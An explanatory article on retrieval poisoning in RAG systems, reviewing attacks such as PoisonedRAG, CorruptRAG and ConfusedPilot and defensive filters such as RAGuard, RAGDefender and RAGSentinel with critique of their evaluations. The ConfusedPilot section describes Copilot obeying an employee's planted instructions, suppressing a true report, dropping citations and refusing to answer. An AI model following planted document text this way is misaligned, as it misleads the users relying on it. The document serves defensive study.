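# Defending retrieval-augmented systems with anomaly detection, data segregation, repository audits and human review

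## How retrieval poisoning works and what was recommended against it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question from passages looked up in a document collection, called the corpus. The corpus may be an encyclopedia, a set of web pages or a company's shared drive. Much of RAG's appeal is that people can change the corpus at any time without retraining the model. A new price list, for example, becomes available to the model as soon as the system has indexed it. Companies use RAG for internal search, customer support and assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from the files they share at work.

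Because of this openness, anyone who can add or edit a document in the corpus can influence the answers other people get, without seeing their questions. Retrieval poisoning is doing this to produce a particular answer. Unlike the older attack of poisoning a model's training data, it leaves the model unchanged.

### From document to answer

A RAG system prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. Software splits each document into passages, and an encoder, a neural network separate from the one that writes the answers, turns each passage into an embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system stores these lists in an index. When a question arrives, five things happen.

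1. The encoder turns the question $Q$ into an embedding as well.
2. The system scores every passage $T_i$ by its similarity to the question, $S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),f_T(T_i))$, where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is usually a dot product or a cosine.
3. It keeps the top-k, the k passages with the highest scores. Most of the experiments below use k = 5.
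4. It pastes those passages into a prompt, together with the question and the operator's standing instructions.
5. The model reads the prompt and writes an answer, often with links to the documents it used.

A planted document enters the index before step 1, just as a legitimate one does. The score in step 2 measures how closely a passage's subject matches the question's, not whether the passage is true or who wrote it. By step 4, the planted passage is in the same block of text as the user's question and the operator's instructions.

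Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, split the attacker's problem into two conditions. The passage has to rank in the top-k for the targeted question, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. Their yardstick, which most later work shares, is the attack success rate: the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. For $M$ questions with chosen wrong answers $R_i$,

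$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}(\text{answer to }Q_i = R_i),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the system gave that answer and 0 otherwise. Meeting one condition alone gets the attacker little or gets there unreliably. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries answered from Wikipedia, texts that merely repeated the question always reached the top five and succeeded 3% of the time. Fabricated claims written with no attention to ranking took about half of the five places and succeeded on 69% of questions. Passages built for both conditions succeeded on 97%.

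### Falsehoods and instructions, outsiders and employees

A planted falsehood is an ordinary but untrue statement, such as a wrong sales figure or the wrong name for a chief executive. The model uses it as information, which is how the designers want it to use retrieved text. A planted instruction is addressed to the model and tells it how to treat other documents or what to reply. If the model follows this text as an instruction rather than using it as information, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. A filter can look for instructions because they have a recognisable form, but a competent falsehood differs from a true document only in its facts, so a filter would already need the correct facts to detect it.

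Attackers also differ in how they reach the corpus. An outsider needs a corpus that draws on public material, and can then edit a Wikipedia page or publish a website and wait for the system to index it. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents are open to malicious editing. An employee can reach the corpus more easily because saving files to the shared drive is part of the job, and a rule that keeps outsiders out doesn't stop her.

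### Alice, Bob and Eve

In *ConfusedPilot* (2024), RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues studied the employee's route on a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team, mostly from the University of Texas at Austin, presented the attack in August 2024 at the AI Village of DEF CON, a hacker conference. The name comes from "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program with broad permissions that is tricked into acting for someone with narrower ones.

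In the example, an invented company sells fleece jackets in a region called Whoville. Alice, the regional sales manager, writes in the fourth-quarter memo that sales rose by between 25% and 65% in all three districts and that the company should expand. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot how the jackets are selling and gets a summary of Alice's memo with a link to it. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, has no part in Bob's decision but wants the company out of Whoville. She writes a second report in the same format, in which sales in the same districts fell by the same percentages, and shares it with Alice and Bob.

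The false report failed on its own. Copilot showed Bob both accounts, one after the other, each with its author and a link, so he could see that they contradicted each other. Any inquiry into the false one would lead to Eve.

Eve then added text addressed to Copilot. When she included an instruction about which document should take precedence, Copilot answered from her report and left out Alice's, wherever in the report the added text appeared. A further instruction made Copilot omit the citation, so Bob could not check the author. When she added text marking the content as not to be shared, Copilot refused to answer at all, which also kept Alice's true figures from Bob. Eve needed no permission to read or change any of Bob's other files.

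RoyChowdhury and colleagues trace these results to how the system builds the prompt. It puts data and instructions in one string of text, and the model has no reliable way to tell where one ends and the other begins. They doubt that strictly separating the two would be desirable, since a user may legitimately ask for a summary that follows the steps in a retrieved tutorial.

The study shows that retrieval poisoning can work against Copilot, but it gives no attack success rate. Its evaluation measured delays instead. After the malicious documents appeared, Copilot took between 74 and 406 seconds to change its answer under the first kind of instruction, depending on how many documents the drive held. The study also measured how long deleted documents continued to affect answers. The printed Copilot answers pair Alice's dollar amounts with Eve's percentages, which makes them look more like edited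 illustrations than raw logs. Much of the study's account also depends on the failure of a plain falsehood, which it shows in only one worked example.

### From five documents to one

Eve's plain falsehood failed because the prompt also contained the truth, whereas in PoisonedRAG most of the retrieved text in the prompt was false. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three datasets and planted five passages per question in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The simulated attacker could neither inspect the retriever nor query the model. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three datasets.

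Five planted passages among millions were enough to dominate the results because the system retrieved only five passages (k = 5). The planted ones filled 96%, 100% and 89% of those places on the three datasets, so the model received almost no other retrieved text.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that planting five passages per question takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. For most of the 50 ordinary questions they examined, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant, so five planted passages were bound to outnumber the relevant ones. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, uses one passage per question. It succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across three datasets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo. The simpler version of PoisonedRAG, limited to one passage, succeeded on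 52% to 83% under the same conditions. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when the system retrieved thirty passages instead of five.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five attacks, each limited to one document, on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. It used only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. Success rates ranged from 25% to 99%, and no attack was strongest in every setting. An attack written as a direct instruction succeeded 91% to 99% of the time on GPT-5.2 but only 53% to 57% on GPT-5.5. CorruptRAG's passage, which reads as a statement of fact, succeeded 69% to 91% of the time on GPT-5.5. The older GPT-4o resisted all five attacks better than GPT-5.2 on all three datasets, so upgrading to a newer model is not a defence in itself.

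In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 61% to 91% for another attack that needs one document per question. These figures deserve more caution because the four victim models were small open models and the corpora were tiny. Those for Natural Questions held 115 to 127 clean passages, compared with 2.7 million in the full collection. The model that generated the poisoned documents was also used by default to judge whether the attack had worked.

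Zou and colleagues, like Zhurekbay and colleagues, count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply. By that rule, Eve's failed attempt on Copilot would count as a success, because Copilot told Bob that sales were down before telling him that they were up. When Zou and colleagues rechecked a set of their results by hand, the success rates changed by at most eight percentage points, so the rule caused little error on the short factual answers they studied. But when a model describes a disagreement at length, the share of readers who come away with the wrong answer could be well below the reported rate.

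All of these results come from demonstrations. The Copilot team filled a SharePoint drive with documents it had generated for the purpose, and the other groups planted passages in copies of public datasets. None of the studies documents an organisation that made a wrong decision or lost money because somebody poisoned its corpus. Both papers from 2026 start with the document already in the corpus, and Lu and colleagues did not evaluate whether a given deployment would grant the write access needed to put it there. The success rates in both papers therefore give the chance that an answer changes once a planted document is in place, and do not measure how often anyone plants one. On this evidence, the case for defending a RAG system in 2026 rests on the attack being feasible and needing few resources, since there is no record of losses.

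### The five measures and where they came from

Within months of the Copilot demonstration, Mandy (2024) recommended five measures in *ConfusedPilot*, a post for the company Symmetry Systems with the same title as the paper. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, republished the post in November 2024.

- Access controls: limit and scrutinise who can upload, modify or delete the documents that the system draws on.
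- Integrity audits: check the repositories regularly for unauthorised changes and malicious content.
- Segmentation: where possible, keep sensitive data isolated from broader collections, so that corrupted information does not spread.
- Security tools made for AI: models that screen prompts, fact-checkers for the retrieved documents, and anomaly detectors that compare the system's answers over time.
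- Human oversight: have people validate critical answers before acting on them, and train employees to read AI output sceptically.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning* gives a shorter version of the list. It reduces the fourth item to tools that monitor the system's outputs for anomalies, leaving out the checks on documents and prompts. In Bob's case, such tools would have nothing to detect until Copilot had started repeating Eve's figures.

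The paper's own section on defences gives a different, shorter list. RoyChowdhury and colleagues discuss validating content by scanning retrieved documents and prompts for malicious text with a product such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, but they add that even a highly accurate detector will miss some attacks and may block legitimate queries. They also propose information flow control inside the language model, which would track each piece of data through the model and stop any output that breaks the rules on who may see it or how far to trust it. They knew of no existing implementation that does this while a model runs.

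Only the security tools appear clearly on both lists. The paper's introduction lists stricter access control as a topic for discussion, but the section on defences doesn't cover it, audits or human review. Mandy says that better architectures will eventually have to separate data from control, which is close to the paper's diagnosis but is not one of his five measures.

On SPARK Lab's *ConfusedPilot* project page, the researchers recommend Prompt Shields, segmentation, auditing, tagging suspected insiders and checking generated answers. They mainly blame badly configured access control and data security, but this doesn't fit their example well. Eve, a saleswoman, broke no access rule when she wrote a report and shared it with her colleagues as part of her normal work. The researchers also warn that a perfect access hierarchy is very hard to build, which seems a better explanation.

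These publications report no tests of the five recommendations in practice. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tried no defence against their attacks, and neither Mandy's post nor the project page reports a trial. The closest result is the paper's measurement of how the attack slowed when the attacker had access to fewer documents. RoyChowdhury and colleagues stress that they attacked a production system with its security mechanisms in place, so whatever checks Copilot ran in 2024 did not stop the attack. That is some evidence about Copilot's safeguards at the time, but very little about a dedicated scanner or a careful audit.

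The advice also served a commercial interest. Mohit Tiwari, who supervised the research, directs the SPARK Lab at the university and is chief executive of Symmetry Systems, a data security company. Mandy's post ends by urging organisations to prioritise tools for "data security posture management", which find and classify an organisation's data and watch it for unusual changes. Limiting who can write to a repository is sensible whoever recommends it, but the list was published as a vendor's recommendation with no supporting measurements, so buyers have reason to ask for some. Amit Zimerman of Oasis Security, another security company, similarly told Infosecurity Magazine that teams should test such tools on real data and not rely on marketing claims.

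### Counting a detector's mistakes

To test a detector, someone has to run it on documents whose status they already know and count its errors in both directions. The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents that the detector lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents that it wrongly flags. Zhang and colleagues ran a test that shows why both are necessary. They used a language model as the detector on Natural Questions, first against planted instructions and then against CorruptRAG's passages. Scaled to 100 poisoned and 100 clean texts in each test, the results come out like this:

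| | Planted instructions | CorruptRAG's passages |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned texts flagged | 95 | 10 |
| Poisoned texts let through | 5 | 90 |
| Clean texts flagged | 1 | 20 |
| Clean texts let through | 99 | 80 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 20% |

This kind of detector was very effective against planted text that reads as an order, but useless against text that reads as a correction of the facts. With the detector running, planted instructions succeeded on 6% of questions, while the two variants of CorruptRAG still succeeded on 94% and 92%. Against CorruptRAG, the detector flagged clean texts at twice the rate of poisoned ones, so the organisation would have done better to ignore it.

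Many detectors give a score for suspicion instead of a yes or no, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a document counts as flagged. A lower threshold catches more poisoned documents and also flags more clean ones. The threshold at which the detector actually runs, with the miss rate and false-positive rate it produces, is the operating point. Researchers can postpone the choice by reporting the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0.5 is a coin toss. For a detector that answers only yes or no, with ties counted as half, it reduces to

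$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{\text{miss rate}+\text{false-positive rate}}{2},$$

which gives 0.97 for the planted instructions in the table and 0.45 for CorruptRAG's passages.

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it does not show the miss rate at the threshold an organisation has chosen. It also does not account for how rare poisoned documents are. The table has equal numbers of poisoned and clean texts, but in a corpus where one document in a hundred thousand is poisoned, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about a thousand false alarms for every poisoned document.

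## How filters look for poisoned documents

Filters usually can't check a document's facts, so most filters against retrieval poisoning look for side effects of the attack. They run after the system retrieves passages for each question, rather than scanning the whole corpus in advance. They compare those few passages with one another, with the question or with ordinary text from the corpus.

### Why a poisoned passage should stand out

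Poisoning probably has side effects because Zou and colleagues' two conditions, ranking in the top-k and producing the attacker's answer, each limit what the attacker can write. To outrank millions of other texts, a passage has to be very close to the question, which is easiest to achieve by repeating the question's words. To change the answer, it has to state or strongly imply the false one.

An attacker who plants several passages for one question has to meet the same two conditions in each, so the passages tend to resemble one another. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, measured this resemblance on MS-MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of search queries and web passages. The average cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.976 among poisoned passages and 0.309 among clean ones.

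Planting a single passage avoids that resemblance but creates another problem for the attacker. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Through the Stealth Lens* that if most of the retrieved passages support the true answer, the poisoned one has to influence the model far more than any other. Fluent wording can't hide this influence, because the attack needs it to succeed. The argument applies to planted instructions as well as planted falsehoods, although a human reader may find a falsehood less suspicious.

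Choudhary and colleagues make the idea precise with a game. An arbiter picks a question and prepares two sets of retrieved passages, one clean and one containing some poisoned passages. The defender receives both in random order and has to pick out the poisoned set. The defender's advantage is

$$\text{Adv}=\left|\Pr[\text{defender picks correctly}]-\tfrac12\right|,$$

which is 0 for a pure guess and ½ for a defender who is always right. An attack is $\tau$-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power has an advantage above $\tau$. The game is easier than the real task, though. A company's filter sees only one set, with no clean copy beside it, and for most questions that set contains no poison at all.

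There is good reason to expect poisoned documents to leave a trace, but a filter needs a trace that ordinary documents lack. Genuine FAQ pages also repeat the user's question and state an answer plainly, and genuine documents often agree with one another.

### Perplexity, for whole texts and for halves

The simplest signal is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text word by word. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, use the score

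$$f(R)=-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i}\log p(r_i\mid r_{0:i-1}),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of words in the text $R$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gave each word after reading the words before it. Strictly, this is the logarithm of perplexity, which puts texts in the same order. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10 and $f$ is about 2.3. At 1 in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000 and $f$ is about 6.9. A perplexity filter flags every text above some threshold, on the assumption that poisoned text reads badly.

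That assumption suited attacks that swapped words or characters until the encoder ranked the text highly, because the result was often gibberish. It fits much less well when a language model writes the poison, because the model favors likely words, which give the text low perplexity. Genuine corpora, meanwhile, are full of part numbers, tables and unusual names that a model predicts poorly. In Cheng and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, a plain perplexity filter flagged a larger share of the clean passages (70%) than of PoisonedRAG's passages (59%).

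Cheng and colleagues' own filter, RAGuard, still uses perplexity but compares it between the two halves of each text. They reason that poisoned text is less coherent than genuine text, so its perplexity varies more between parts. For example, PoisonedRAG's simpler passages begin with the question itself and continue with a fabricated claim. The filter has five steps.

1. Retrieve 15 passages instead of 5, so that five planted ones cannot fill the set.
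2. Split each passage into two chunks, $R^{\text{pre}}$ and $R^{\text{post}}$, and compute the difference $f(R^{\text{pre}})-f(R^{\text{post}})$ and the larger of the two scores.
3. Compute the similarity between the passage and the question.
4. Compare these three numbers with those of 1,000 texts drawn at random from the corpus. Discard the passage if its difference falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the sample, or if its larger score or its similarity falls in the highest 2.5%.
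5. Pass the five highest-ranked survivors to the model.

These cut-offs would discard at most 10% of random texts from the corpus. But the system retrieves passages for their similarity to the question, so they are closer to it than almost everything else in the corpus. Taken literally, step 4 would discard nearly every retrieved passage, so the experiments must have used another cut-off that the paper does not describe.

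Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on three original datasets and two copies that a language model had reworded. They took 100 questions with short, definite answers from each dataset, planted five passages per question and had GPT-3.5 write the answers. They measured RAGuard's miss rate and false-positive rate against PoisonedRAG on the three original datasets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage.

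| Miss rate / false-positive rate | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain perplexity | 41% / 70% | 42% / 40% | 59% / 70% |
| Perplexity window by window | 29% / 20% | 29% / 20% | 27% / 19% |
| RAGuard | 4% / 3% | 8% / 4% | 6% / 10% |

With RAGuard running, the system answered at least 99.8% of questions correctly when there was no attack and at least 97% under each of four attacks. Cheng and colleagues describe the added delay as slight. In their adaptive tests, RAGuard missed 4% to 8% of poisoned texts when GPT-4 paraphrased them and 1% to 2% when people rewrote them by hand.

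A reduced version of RAGuard, with only the difference and similarity tests, flagged 40% of clean texts on Natural Questions, while the full version flagged 3%. The full version uses the same two tests and adds a third reason to discard a text, so with the same thresholds it would flag at least as many. The two versions probably ran with different thresholds.

The accompanying theorem guarantees that the share of correct answers is at least $1-e^{-ck}$, with $c=\tfrac13(\tfrac12-x)^2x$, where $x$ is the share of poisoned texts in the corpus multiplied by the chance that one slips past the filters. For k = 5, this guarantee is at most about 3% for any $x$, apparently because of an algebra error in the proof. Even with the error corrected, the proof would assume that retrieved passages are drawn at random from the corpus, but attackers write their passages to be retrieved far more often than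 chance.

### Passages that resemble one another

TrustRAG (Huichi Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looks for planted passages by their resemblance to one another. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages. The first groups the embeddings of the retrieved passages by K-means clustering, which assigns each embedding to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until the groups stop changing. TrustRAG then removes groups that look like an attack. In the second stage, it compares the remaining passages by cosine similarity and by ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, and the language model checks them against what it learned in training.

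This last comparison is TrustRAG's main strength, because it brings in evidence from outside the retrieved set. If the model already knows the capital of France, it has grounds to reject five passages that all name Lyon. But organisations use RAG largely for things the model doesn't know, such as Alice's fourth-quarter sales figures. A genuine new price list also contradicts what the model learned in training, as a forged one does.

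Quan and colleagues compared TrustRAG with their own filter on 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote the answers, and one of the ten retrieved passages was poisoned. With TrustRAG, attacks succeeded 7% to 27% of the time, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence. Accuracy on clean questions was 68% to 89%. TrustRAG increased the time per question from half a second to about 2.5 to 2.8 seconds.

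Quan and colleagues argue that TrustRAG's clustering fails when two different attacks each plant a passage, because the two passages don't form a group. Their measurements don't support this, since such mixed attacks succeeded 8% to 23% of the time. Cheng and colleagues retested TrustRAG and found that it discarded many more clean texts than RAGuard did.

Kim and colleagues' RAGDefender uses the same resemblance, but without using a language model as a judge. It first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned, then identifies which ones.

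For a question that a single passage can answer, RAGDefender merges the most similar passages step by step until two groups remain. It also picks out the five most distinctive words in the retrieved set by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one passage but rare across the others. It then counts the passages that contain more than half of those words. If $N$ is that count, $|R|$ the number of retrieved passages and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smaller group, the estimate is

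$$N_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}n_{\min} & \text{if } N\le |R|/2,\\ |R|-n_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the distinctive words appear in most passages, RAGDefender treats the larger group as poisoned. For questions that need several passages, it counts the passages whose mean and median similarity to the rest both exceed the overall level.

The second stage lists the most similar pairs of passages, as many pairs as $N_{\text{adv}}$ passages can form. A passage's score is the sum of the squared similarities of the listed pairs it belongs to, and RAGDefender removes the $N_{\text{adv}}$ passages with the highest scores. Averaged over six models on Natural Questions, the attack success rate was 5% with both stages, compared with 34% with the first alone and 52% with the second alone.

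RAGDefender can work even when poisoned passages outnumber the rest, because it can treat the larger group as the poisoned one. Kim and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO with four open models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each Natural Questions set held one passage with the answer, four irrelevant ones and up to 30 poisoned ones. With 20 poisoned passages, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate against Gemini from 89% to 2%. Without an attack, it lowered Gemini's accuracy on the same dataset by 2% and did not measurably change the other models' accuracy.

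The filter took about 0.8 seconds per question on an ordinary processor. RobustRAG, which queries the model about each passage separately, averaged 9.6 seconds. In the adaptive tests on MS-MARCO, attack success rates were between 5% and 15%. On Natural Questions, the rate was 18% when the attacker planted several groups of passages, each with a different false answer.

The design of the Natural Questions test favours RAGDefender. Only one passage in each set contains the answer, so true passages never form a tight group. Five near-identical copies of a travel policy on a company drive would form one, and the filter could mistake them for an attack.

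Even in the test, RAGDefender seems to discard much of the clean text. For a set of 20 poisoned and five clean passages, Kim and colleagues report a detection rate of 94% and an average estimate of 21.4 poisoned passages. If the detection rate is the share of poisoned passages removed, the filter removed about 19 of them and between two and three of the clean ones.

The protection also varied with the RAG system that used the filter. In the most heavily poisoned Natural Questions test, attack success fell from 73% to 5% in Self-RAG but only from 89% to 62% in BlendedRAG. Attacks with a single poisoned passage, which has no near-copy for the filter to compare it with, still succeeded on 20% of HotpotQA questions with one of the open models.

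### Where the model's attention goes

Choudhary and colleagues look for influence directly. For each word or word fragment (token) that a language model writes, it computes attention weights over the text it has already read. These weights govern how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. Choudhary and colleagues average them over all of the model's layers and parallel attention units, which gives a table $A$ whose entry $A[i,j]$ is the mean weight from the i-th token of the answer to the j-th token of the input. A passage's score adds up the weights on its $\alpha$ most attended tokens, and its normalised score is its share of the total:

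$$\text{Score}(z_t)=\sum_{i}\;\sum_{j\in \text{Top}_\alpha(z_t)}A[i,j],\qquad \text{share}(z_t)=\frac{\text{Score}(z_t)}{\sum_{s}\text{Score}(z_s)}.$$

The Attention-Variance Filter removes passages that receive an abnormally high share of attention. Ten passages with equal attention would each have a share of 0.10. If a poisoned passage took 0.55, the other nine would average 0.05, and the spread between passages would be much larger.

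Choudhary and colleagues explicitly assume that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned and that the clean ones agree on the right answer, with at least two supporting it. They also assume that the defender can read attention weights, either from the model that writes the answers or from an open model used in its place. Finally, they assume that the attacker wants the system to give a particular answer rather than, for example, change its tone or leak private data.

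The requirement for two supporting passages matters because if only one document contains the true answer, a model that answers correctly will concentrate its attention on that document, and the filter may remove it.

The evaluation covered four datasets, five models and five attacks. Accuracy was up to about 20% higher than with earlier defences, and scoring needed no extra pass through the model. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues present attention as a convenient proxy for influence and do not claim it measures what caused an answer.

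### RAGSentinel and the shift each passage causes

In August 2026, Quan and colleagues proposed measuring influence with a separate "surrogate" encoder instead of the model that writes the answers. They use the open model BGE-M3 by default and record its hidden state, the list of numbers it holds internally after reading a prompt. They expect a false claim to move the hidden state in a different direction from the true ones, however it is worded, because the attacker can edit the text but can't control how the encoder represents it.

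With $k$ retrieved passages, RAGSentinel works as follows.

1. It gives the encoder the question alone and records the hidden state $h_0$. Then it gives it the question with each passage in turn and records $h_i$. The shift that passage $i$ causes is $\delta_i=h_i-h_0$.
2. It drops the dimensions of the hidden state that barely respond to any passage. To stay, a dimension's largest response has to reach the median response plus the median absolute deviation, a measure of typical spread.
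3. It shortens unusually long shifts to a cap, so that no single passage dominates the next step. The result is $\bar\delta_i$.
4. It subtracts the average shift, $z_i=\bar\delta_i-\frac1k\sum_j\bar\delta_j$. Every passage about the question moves the encoder towards the question's topic, and without this step that common movement would make all the passages look alike. The remainder $z_i$ is the passage's residual.
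5. It finds the geometric median of the residuals, $c=\arg\min_x\sum_i\lVert x-z_i\rVert$, the point whose total distance to all of them is smallest.
6. It gives each passage a distance $d_i=(1-\lambda)\,(1-\cos(z_i,c))+\lambda\,d_i^{\text{local}}$. The first part measures how far the passage points away from the median. The second is its average cosine distance to its nearest neighbours, and the weight $\lambda$ depends on which part varies more for that question.
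7. It sets a filtering radius. If $R$ is the smallest distance that covers half of the passages, the radius is $R\left(1+\frac{1}{1+\sigma_d}\right)$, where $\sigma_d$ measures the relative spread of the distances. Passages outside the radius count as poisoned.
8. Of the passages inside the radius, it sends the closest $\lceil k/2\rceil$ to the model, that is, half of them rounded up.

The central idea is to use the geometric median, because extreme values in the minority move it much less than they move an average. If nine values are 0 and one is 100, the average is 10 and the median is 0. When Quan and colleagues used the average in step 5 instead, attack success rates with one of the models rose from 4–9% to 8–13%.

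The filtering radius has no effect on which passages the model receives. It is never smaller than $R$, so at least half of the passages always fall inside it, and step 8 then keeps only the closest half. The radius does affect the reported error rates. In a test with one of the three models, RAGSentinel missed 5% to 10% of poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 1% to 6% of clean ones. But with one poisoned passage among ten, at most five of the nine clean passages can reach the model, so RAGSentinel withholds at least 44% of the clean ones.

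#### The theorem

Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel removes every poisoned passage if three assumptions hold. Let $k'$ be the number of poisoned passages among the $k$ retrieved.

- Honest majority: $k'<k/2$.
- Consensus: the residuals of clean passages lie close together, with no two more than $\Delta_E$ apart. Their average has a length of at least $r_0$.
- Separation: the cosine distance between any poisoned residual and any clean one is at least $\gamma$.

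The first step of the proof limits how far poisoned passages can drag the geometric median away from the clean average:

$$\eta_c=\frac{k}{k-2k'}\,\Delta_E .$$

For ten passages, this limit is 1.25 times $\Delta_E$ with one poisoned passage and 5 times $\Delta_E$ with four. With five, the denominator is zero and there is no limit.

The proof then compares the poisoned passage with the smallest distance $d_i$ and the clean passage with the largest. The gap between them is at least

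$$G=(1-\lambda)(L-U)+\lambda\left(\frac{m-k'+1}{m}\,\gamma-\Delta_{\text{pair}}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the smallest possible distance between a poisoned passage and the median, and $U$ is the largest possible distance between a clean passage and the median. $m$ is the number of neighbours in step 6, and $\Delta_{\text{pair}}$ is the largest cosine distance between two clean passages. If $r_0>\eta_c$, $\gamma>\Delta_{\text{pair}}$ and $G$ is larger than the extra width that step 7 adds to the radius, the model receives $\lceil k/2\rceil$ passages, all clean.

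These conditions are hard to meet. Step 4 makes the residuals sum to zero, so with one poisoned passage among ten, the average clean residual is a ninth as long as the poisoned one. The requirement $r_0>\eta_c$ then holds only if the poisoned residual is more than eleven times as long as the widest gap between any two clean residuals. The clean passages would have to affect the encoder almost identically. Quan and colleagues do not report how often real retrieved sets meet the conditions.

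A sceptic would question the assumption that wrong documents are separated from true ones. Quan and colleagues write in their introduction that rewording a text can't erase the trace of a false claim, but their theorem assumes the trace exists. In a remark on the assumption, they concede that some wrong documents may not be separated in this way.

#### The tests

In the experiments, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B answered 100 randomly chosen questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. When one of ten passages was poisoned, three attacks had success rates of 3% to 11% with the defence, compared with 24% to 65% without it. When any of three other surrogate encoders replaced BGE-M3, the rates with the defence were 1% to 9%. Answering a question took 0.9 to 1.2 seconds with the defence and about half a second without it. In the adaptive tests, attack success rates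 were 3% to 11%.

On clean questions, Mistral's accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points, but Llama's fell from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO. Llama's drop is a large loss if most questions are never attacked.

Protection weakened well before poisoned passages became the majority. Averaged over the three datasets, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 6% of questions when one of the ten passages was poisoned, 12% with two, 22% with three and 36% with four. Even with four, six of the ten passages were clean, so the consensus or the separation must have failed on many of those questions.

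In one of RAGSentinel's published examples, the question asks which network broadcast a certain sitcom episode, and the answer is NBC. RAGSentinel rejected both planted passages, which named Fox. But it placed a passage about an educational video on teenage love closest to the consensus, ahead of two that named NBC. Passages can evidently agree in the encoder's hidden state without agreeing about the answer. The distances printed in these examples reach almost 4, although the published formula can't give more than 2, so the code and the formula seem to differ.

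### Five passages and a dishonest majority

An example with invented numbers shows what a majority rule does. Jacket sales in Whoville rose. Bob asks how jackets are selling there, and the system retrieves five passages. Each passage moves the encoder 10 units towards the topic of jacket sales, and a further amount towards either "sales rose" (positive) or "sales fell" (negative).

Subtracting the average removes the 10 units that all the passages share and leaves one number per passage. The geometric median of single numbers is the ordinary median. A passage's cosine distance from the median is 0 if the two have the same sign and 2 if they have opposite signs. The example skips steps 2 and 3 (the comparison with neighbours and the radius) and keeps the three closest passages.

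Suppose first that Eve has planted two reports, D and E. The further shifts have a median of 2 and an average of 0, so subtracting the average changes nothing.

| Passage | Further shift | Residual | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 3 | 3 | 0 | kept |
| B (true) | 4 | 4 | 0 | kept |
| C (true) | 2 | 2 | 0 | kept |
| D (poisoned) | −4 | −4 | 2 | discarded |
| E (poisoned) | −5 | −5 | 2 | discarded |

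The filter works perfectly. Suppose Eve then plants a third report, which pushes passage C out of the top five. The average becomes −1 and the median of the residuals becomes −2.

| Passage | Further shift | Residual | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 3 | 4 | 2 | discarded |
| B (true) | 4 | 5 | 2 | discarded |
| F (poisoned) | −3 | −2 | 0 | kept |
| D (poisoned) | −4 | −3 | 0 | kept |
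| E (poisoned) | −5 | −4 | 0 | kept |

Without a filter, Bob's assistant would have received two true passages along with the three false ones, and it might have reported that they disagreed, as Copilot did with Eve's plain falsehood. The filter removes the two true passages, which were the only evidence that could have made Bob suspicious, and leaves the three false reports that sales fell.

A better geometric measure wouldn't fix this, because a filter that uses only the pattern the passages form can't distinguish three matching falsehoods and two truths from three matching truths and two falsehoods. Choudhary and colleagues argue more generally that without an outside source of truth, no defence can guarantee protection once most of the retrieved passages are poisoned.

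The honest-majority assumption comes from research on training a model across many computers, some of which may send false updates. There, an attacker must control most of the machines to gain a majority. In a corpus, one person can write any number of documents, and these filters count passages regardless of who wrote them. Choudhary and colleagues consider majority attacks impractical because planting and maintaining many passages takes substantial resources, especially when the system searches the open web. That is plausible for Google's index but much less so for a shared drive where Eve can save three files in a minute. Zou and colleagues' original attack already held a majority of the top five retrieved passages.

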